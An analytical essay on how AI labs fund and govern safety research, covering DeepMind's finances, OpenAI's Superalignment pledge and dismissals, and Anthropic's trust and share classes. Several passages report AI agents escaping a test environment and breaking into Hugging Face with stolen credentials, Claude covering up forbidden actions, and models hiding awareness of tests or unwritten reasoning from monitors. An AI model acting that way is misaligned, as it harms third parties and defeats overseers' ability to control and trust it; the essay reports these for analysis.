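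Suppose a laboratory spends £100 million in a year. If its parent lends it the money and later waives the debt, the laboratory reports a loss of £100 million. If a sister company instead pays it £110 million for research services, it reports a profit of £10 million before tax. The research and the staff are the same in both cases, and no customer outside the group has paid for them. When the parent combines the accounts of all its companies, the sister company's payment and the laboratory's income cancel out, which removes the £10 million profit and leaves the £100 million cost.

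DeepMind's revenue jumped in 2020 because Alphabet started to pay it more than its costs, when it had previously paid less and lent the difference. The resulting profit is therefore not evidence that DeepMind's research had begun to pay for itself. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suggestion that "creative accounting" lay behind the jump, but nothing in the accounts supports the impropriety that phrase implies.

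Turnover doesn't measure demand either. It fell by £284 million in 2022, which at an ordinary company would mean that customers were leaving. But DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023) shows that costs fell by £244 million in the same year, mainly because DeepMind spent less on staff, including their pay in shares. In 2024 turnover fell again, but profit rose by more than half. DeepMind did not explain the wider margin.

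Alphabet can also take money back. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) records a dividend to Alphabet of £175 million for 2023, more than that year's profit. DeepMind's profits from 2020 to 2024 totaled about £494 million, slightly more than its loss for 2019. At the end of 2024 it still had an accumulated deficit of £559 million. Its overall finances were healthy because its owner had contributed £1,115 million in capital, almost exactly the amount of debt waived in 2019.

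### What Alphabet got for its money

From 2019 to 2024, DeepMind's operating costs totalled about £6.3 billion, but this is an incomplete measure of what the research cost Alphabet. At the end of 2024 the British company owned physical assets worth £176,000, all furniture and fittings, so the computers that trained its models belonged to other parts of the group. DeepMind's costs may include some charges for those computers, but the accounts do not show how much.

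One of DeepMind's first practical benefits to Google was cheaper cooling for data centres. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software cut the energy needed to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%. Google used about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, and cooling and other overheads took about one-eleventh of its data centres' power. Even if all of that overhead was for cooling and the software cut it by 40% everywhere, the saving would be about 0.44 terawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that would be worth roughly $27 million a year, or about 3% of DeepMind's costs in 2019.

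In 2017, Google's voice assistant began using WaveNet, DeepMind's speech-synthesis system, which made its voice sound more natural. Google does not charge users for the voice, so nobody can say how much revenue WaveNet brought in.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was probably DeepMind's most valuable contribution to the public. DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free in 2022, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Most of the benefit goes to biologists and future patients, but Alphabet keeps some through Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company it also owns. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million up front, with almost $3 billion more if the drugs succeed. AlphaFold also helps Alphabet recruit scientists and improves its reputation.

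Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, is the strongest commercial argument for having paid for DeepMind. The shareholder letter accompanying Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports sales of more than 8 million paid seats for the business version within a few months. Gemini also protects Google's search advertising, which brought in about $198 billion in 2024, from AI systems that answer questions people used to type into a search engine. If 40% of that revenue were profit, DeepMind would have covered its recorded costs for that year, about $1.4 billion, by preventing the loss of slightly less than 2% of search revenue. The true threshold is higher because the accounts leave out some of the cost of Gemini. Google's other AI researchers also deserve much of the credit, since they invented the transformer, the design that Gemini and its competitors use.

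The earlier products therefore do not come close to justifying DeepMind's cost financially. The laboratory was worth the money to Alphabet mainly as insurance against being overtaken in AI, and that insurance worked only if Alphabet could redirect the laboratory when a threat appeared.

### The attempt to become independent

For years, DeepMind's founders sought a separate legal structure, such as one used by nonprofit groups, to prevent Google from having that kind of control. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's leaders had told their staff in April.

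DeepMind's accounts show that it had little power to insist on independence. Other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. With each set of accounts, Google promises to support it for at least twelve months from the date the directors approve them. Neither of its two directors in 2024 was a founder. If DeepMind had tried to leave, it would have had no staff, no computers and no other customer. It would have needed a long-term funding commitment as well as a new legal form, and Google had little reason to give billions of pounds to a laboratory it could no longer direct.

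In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research team in California. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which had about 6,000 employees in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. Alphabet also moved DeepMind's results out of "Other Bets", the part of its accounts for experimental businesses, and into central costs that it does not assign to any one business, although the British company continued to charge its sister companies fees.

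DeepMind told Companies House that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". This may be true of the legal entity, but DeepMind described itself differently afterwards. In its 2022 accounts, it said that it specialised in machine-learning research and that its mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In its 2023 accounts, it said that it specialised in "AI systems development" and that its mission was to build AI responsibly and improve billions of people's lives. Its academic donations and sponsorships rose to £14.4 million in 2023, then fell to £3.9 million in 2024.

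The merger gave researchers more computing power and a direct route into products, which PARC had lacked. It also gave the parent more reason to control what they published. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers by six months if it considered them strategically important. Such a rule does not have to cover safety papers, but it could, because many of them describe how the company's best models work.

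In August 2026 Alphabet tightened its control again. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini without the title of chief executive, and he reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google was under pressure at the time because its next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors.

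Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day. He and three other former Google researchers founded Discovery Loop to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Dean said that working outside a public company let the team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Discovery Loop has more legal independence than DeepMind ever obtained, but it still relies on Alphabet, which is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing.

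Alphabet has less spare cash than when it was covering DeepMind's losses. Spending on AI infrastructure pushed its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, below zero in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). Its shares fell by more than 10%. Alphabet can borrow and is in no danger of running out of money to pay its researchers, but researchers whose work does not improve Gemini now have to compete for money with data centres that its managers consider essential.

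## Safety teams inside AI companies

Safety researchers at an AI company need the same chips as the colleagues who train and sell its models. Even at Anthropic, whose revenue for the third quarter of 2026 Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion, a chip running a safety experiment cannot also serve a paying customer or train the next model. How many chips a safety team gets therefore depends on how the company's leaders divide them among these uses.

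### How a team gets people and chips

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, decided how to split the company's computing power between products and research. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because there were never enough chips for all the good proposals.

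Under a system like this, a safety team gets a computing allowance rather than its own chips, and the leaders who granted the allowance can cut it when a product launch runs late. Leaders also approve how many people the team can have. The team then has to recruit people who could instead be building the company's best-known models.

Computing power increasingly does work that used to require more staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A safety researcher with a large computing allowance can therefore direct a team of agents, but people still need to check the results. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so a team with plenty of chips and few people would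 run more experiments than it could review.

A public pledge is of little use to a safety team unless it specifies how much computing power the team will get, when, and who can take it away. OpenAI's best-known pledge did not specify most of these terms.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

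The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, excluding anything it secured later. It was also unclear whether the team would get the full 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The table shows what each reading would mean for an imaginary company that starts with 100 chips and doubles the number every year.

| Year | Company's chips | Team's share if it always has 20 chips | Team's share if it always has 5 chips |
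|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even on the generous reading, the team would end up with one chip in forty.

OpenAI never published how much computing power the team received. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, in the same week that Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year programme and moved the remaining members to other research groups. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise comes from anonymous sources and a leader who had just quit, but their accounts agree, and OpenAI could have responded by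 publishing the amount of computing power it gave the team.

The team did produce research that outsiders could not have done. In December 2023 it published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superhuman AI. The researchers trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Many of those answers were wrong, but on language tasks GPT-4 still typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when the researchers used a technique that encouraged it to favour its own answers over the weaker model's.

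OpenAI also lost many of the people who worked on such problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left its governance team, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. AGI means AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. Kokotajlo attributed the decline to people giving up individually, not to a coordinated purge.

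### The commercial case

Anthropic makes the most explicit argument that safety research is good business. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Daniela Amodei, its president, argued at a *WIRED* event in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product. The argument is most convincing for business customers, because a company that lets an AI agent change its customer records has far more to lose from an unpredictable model than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

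AI companies have to fund some safety work to comply with regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers need competent staff to do this, but legal compliance justifies funding only as much work as regulators demand.

Safety research also helps with recruitment. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and Leike joined within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. But employees drawn by safety research may also leave over safety. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week in February.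 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September over safety concerns, and in November he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

Safety incidents can be expensive and embarrassing for AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI had to bring in METR to investigate. Research that made agents easier to contain could have prevented the incident.

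A reputation for safety can also hurt a company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told prospective investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, so the filing is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave.

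The argument from avoided incidents is least reliable for the worst incidents, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion in late November, according to Nolan. Suppose a company of that size has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would wipe it out and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for shareholders and $100 billion a year for other people. Shareholders would gain from spending only up to $1 billion a year to remove the risk, although removing it is worth about a hundred times as much.

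A prospectus has the same limit because it is written for potential investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for telling the rest of the public little about the risks they face, and calls for a second document covering those risks.

### Which research the case covers

Anthropic's descriptions of its teams suggest that the commercial case for safety research is stronger for some teams than for others. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team both studies the risks of AI models and designs the persona of Claude, the company's AI assistant. Customers notice the persona whenever they use Claude, so the team would be worth paying for even if nobody cared about long-term risks.

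Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how AI affects people's thinking, work and relationships. The company promises on its *Societal Impacts* page to use the findings to improve its products. That gives it a reason to fund the team, but a weaker reason to welcome a finding that some people would be better off using Claude less. AT&T faced a similar choice when it kept Bell Labs' answering machine off the market.

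Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in AI models and gathers evidence for officials and companies, for example about AI and cybersecurity. According to the company's *Frontier Red Team* page, the team also builds early versions of defences and offers to look for security flaws in open-source software. Many of the people it protects will never pay Anthropic, but the company gains influence and a good reputation with governments, which may also become customers.

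| Kind of research | Commercial reason to pay for it | How well the case covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Making models honest and reliable | Customers get a better product | Well |
| Monitoring agents at work | Fewer accidents and easier sales to businesses | Well |
| Blocking help with weapons | Regulation and reputation, although filters sometimes refuse legitimate requests | Partly |
| Studying effects on users | Product improvements, unless the findings discourage use | Partly |
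| Warning governments about new dangers | Influence and reputation | Weakly |
| Fully explaining how models work | Possible benefits many years away | Weakly |
| Controlling AI far more capable than today's | Recruitment, and insurance for a company that expects to build it | Weakly |

These ratings describe companies' incentives, not their actions. OpenAI funded the Superalignment team even though the team's work belongs in the last row, but the company could also cut that work without any customer noticing.

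### The turn towards quicker results

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from one of the weakly covered kinds of research. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the previous year it had shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it kept some basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

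Lindsey gives technical reasons for the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while the need for practical tools had grown. Claude had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what it had been "thinking". Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less useful for spotting trouble, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

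*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one practical tool for translating a language model's internal activity into ordinary language. While a model runs, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe those numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone. Both copies were rewarded when the reconstruction was close to the original, which pushed the descriptions to contain useful information. The training did not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods.

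They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

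Pressure from investors does not explain Anthropic's shift well, because the shift had taken a year and the company's shares had begun trading only two weeks before the announcement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well, and chose those it was better placed than others to solve. The teams at both companies probably changed course because the older approach had disappointed them.

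Even so, the result resembles what happened at Philips when product divisions began to pay for research. More of the work already has a user, and fewer people are working on questions that may take ten years to answer. If full reverse-engineering turns out to be possible after all, a company would have little commercial reason to keep pursuing it.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

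Companies also argue that some safety research must be done where the most capable models are. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Recent models support the first point, because they have changed in ways that researchers with only older models could not have studied. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

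Some methods also require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, for example, needs the original model's weights to train its two copies. The researchers released their code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders can study the method, but they cannot use it to check the latest Claude unless Anthropic gives them access. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for employing them, because a company could also give that access to people it does not pay.

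The main objection is that this kind of safety research speeds up the development of dangerous AI. Its findings sometimes improve the product, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The need for a frontier model can also become a reason to build one. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing, Anthropic's business plan centered on using AI to build better AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

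Whether a safety-minded AI company reduces risk depends largely on what its competitors would have done without it. If they would have built equally capable models just as soon, the company adds little danger, and its research is a gain. If its models push competitors to move faster, everyone has less time to use what its safety team discovers. The effect also depends on the kind of research. A method for detecting whether a model is treating a situation as a test mostly helps people who check models, while a method for making agents follow long instructions also makes them more powerful and easier to sell.

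### Figures for safety work

Anthropic has published the most direct figure for a company's internal safety effort. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and that research and development carried out by AI itself took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

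The 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. If half of Anthropic's computing power went to customers, safety research would have used about 3% of the total. The estimate covers a single week, so one large training run or safety audit could have changed the result. Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety, and the estimate does not include salaries. Still, 6% of $10 billion in research computing would be $600 million, more than Manifund counted in grants from Coefficient Giving in all of 2025.

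No equivalent figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to be public. Constantin's 20% figure for OpenAI's monitoring is not comparable because it is not a share of research computing. Members of Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year, but they did not give its size. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, but there is no public count of how many work on safety. Such a count would become a less useful measure of how much research a team can do as agents do more of the work.

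Results are another possible measure. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page lists former safety goals with their target dates. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The programme pays people who find such flaws. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties run on the biological weapons filters between April and September. It declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can learn more from this than from a budget about whether the filters are being tested better. But Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and can change the goals it has not yet met.

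Anthropic is not known to have reported safety spending separately in its October 2026 prospectus. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development spending, but not how much of it went to safety. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing cover cash, profits and computing commitments but do not mention a safety budget. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose does not commit the company to any particular amount of research.

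### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have better access to models and computing power than outsiders do, but their employer can end that access at once. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Korbak was also METR's technical point of contact.

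OpenAI says the three people it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, and said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what the violations were or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was being fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to make sure AI models could still be monitored, said he believed OpenAI had fired them for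 putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access, and that the way it had handled the dismissals was making other employees afraid to speak.

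Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without seeing the evidence against the three. Employees can break rules about confidential information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce such rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble. METR had already published its report on the break-in in late August, so the dismissals did not stop that investigation, but they removed two of the people who knew most about it. Korbak said that OpenAI told him in a meeting that it no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

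## Company charters and trusts meant to protect a safety mission

A company's leaders can cut a safety team's computing power or dismiss its staff. The leaders answer to a board of directors, and at most companies the shareholders elect the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who chooses the directors, so that investors cannot simply vote for more profit and less caution. One way to test these arrangements is to ask who could refuse if investors wanted to halve the budget for safety research that may take ten years to produce anything useful.

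### What the law asks of directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations registered in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

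The law does not set how much weight directors must give each interest, so it permits spending on safety without requiring it. It treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. If a board spends $500 million on research into how models might hide their goals, a shareholder who sues over the lost profit will probably lose. A shareholder who sues over the neglected mission will probably also lose if the board later cancels the whole programme to pay for a product launch.

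Only shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh safety against profit, and only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million when that is less. Someone injured by an AI system may be able to sue over the injury, but not over the directors' decision. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and the board chooses the standards for measuring success. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say this kind of discretion gives Anthropic wide leeway. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

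Public benefit status makes a clearer difference when someone wants to buy the company. A 1986 ruling involving the cosmetics maker Revlon requires directors of an ordinary company to seek the best price reasonably available once they decide to sell control. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that in July 2026 a Delaware court held, for the first time in a written decision, that this rule does not bind public benefit corporations. MPower Financing, a lender short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims because independent directors had made an informed decision. An AI company's board could rely on the ruling to reject a high bid from a buyer who planned to close its safety teams. But the MPower plaintiffs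 never challenged how the directors had weighed the public benefit, so the court did not have to decide what would count as weighing it improperly.

Public benefit status is also fairly easy to give up. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only its board's approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes to drop it, unless its charter requires more.

At a public benefit corporation with no other protection for its safety mission, the directors could refuse to halve the safety budget and would probably win any lawsuit that followed. But the shareholders could replace them at the next election with directors who would agree to the cut.

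### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders to demand cuts, but it depended on donors. Although its backers had pledged $1 billion, it received only about $130 million in donations, far too little to pay for the computing power it later wanted.

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Investors had no right to elect or remove board members.

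OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, while *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) mentions reports that safety concerns played a part.

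The board had the legal power to keep control of OpenAI, but the company would have lost most of its staff. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computers. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Six months later, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team without comparable resistance.

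In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them, then worth roughly $130 billion, which now pays for its grants. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change on conditions that gave the Foundation several powers over safety:

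- It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own rules.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

The last of these is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule. OpenAI could argue that a research budget is a business matter, but if a court or attorney general decided it was a safety question, the directors could not cut the budget merely to please investors.

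Investors who wanted to halve the safety budget therefore could not replace a board that refused. If the board agreed to the cut, the Foundation could dismiss it. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so those able to object would mostly be those who had approved the cut. The committee's chair is an exception because the chair must stay off the company's board. However, the committee's clearest power is to stop a release, and cutting research with a ten-year horizon would not make the current model more dangerous.

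Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members were no more constrained than the 2023 board. He is less concerned that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, since the Foundation keeps its veto. He is more worried that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

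### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders could choose a structure from the start because they had no nonprofit to convert. They added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a stated aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

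The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects and removes the directors in four of them. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 sets out the voting rights of each share class.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | Most matters put to shareholders, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
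| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | The same matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Public investors can vote on the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but the founders can outvote them whenever a majority of the founders agree on how to use their Class F share. If there is no majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share lapses after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share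 has no expiry date.

The founders need very little of the company's stock to keep this control. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Together, the seven founders own roughly 10% of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged to do, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote.

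The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Their chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. A fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Even without owning shares, a trustee who might later want such a job has a reason not to annoy the company's managers.

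The trust has also been slow to use its main power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, so for those five months it lacked the board majority it was entitled to. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

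### Who can change or overrule the trust

Gioino reported in June 2026, before Anthropic's listing, that a large enough majority of the company's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. According to loops, the company's charter contained no such power. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several groups of shareholders. loops inferred that the investors' power must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip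 notes* (2026).

The trust can still be overruled, but by different people. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Outside investors cannot win a general shareholder vote on their own, so they would need the founders' support.

Employees also have a say over one of the trust's four board seats, which has "designated" status, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. When the trust nominates a director for this seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can withhold its approval and let the employees decide. If the committee and the employees both oppose the trust, it can be sure of only three of the seven board seats.

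If investors wanted Anthropic's long-horizon safety budget halved, the founders could refuse first, because they run the company and shareholders cannot vote them out while they stay united. If the founders gave in, the four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three and block the cut, provided all four seats were filled and the four agreed. The founders would then need the employees' help to overrule the trust.

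The trust might not learn of the cut in time. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a very capable model to someone else, but a smaller research budget is a much more ordinary decision. The trustees would have to hear about it from the directors they had chosen, who would have to notice it among the other changes in a very large computing budget.

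### Whether guardians help the mission

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that directors need the right incentives when their decisions will affect people far beyond the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example of what can happen without such protection. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, its directors could not easily have refused a very high price, even if they had thought him the wrong person to control a public forum.

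Anthropic also says it has already given up revenue for its mission. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes a draft of the prospectus in which the company says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. This is the kind of choice the structure is meant to protect, but it is weak evidence that the structure works, because the founders made the choice themselves and nobody tried to stop them. Concentrating on business customers may also have been more profitable.

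Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think that people appointed to guard a mission can damage it. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, though some of that loss came after an unrelated failed takeover bid. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

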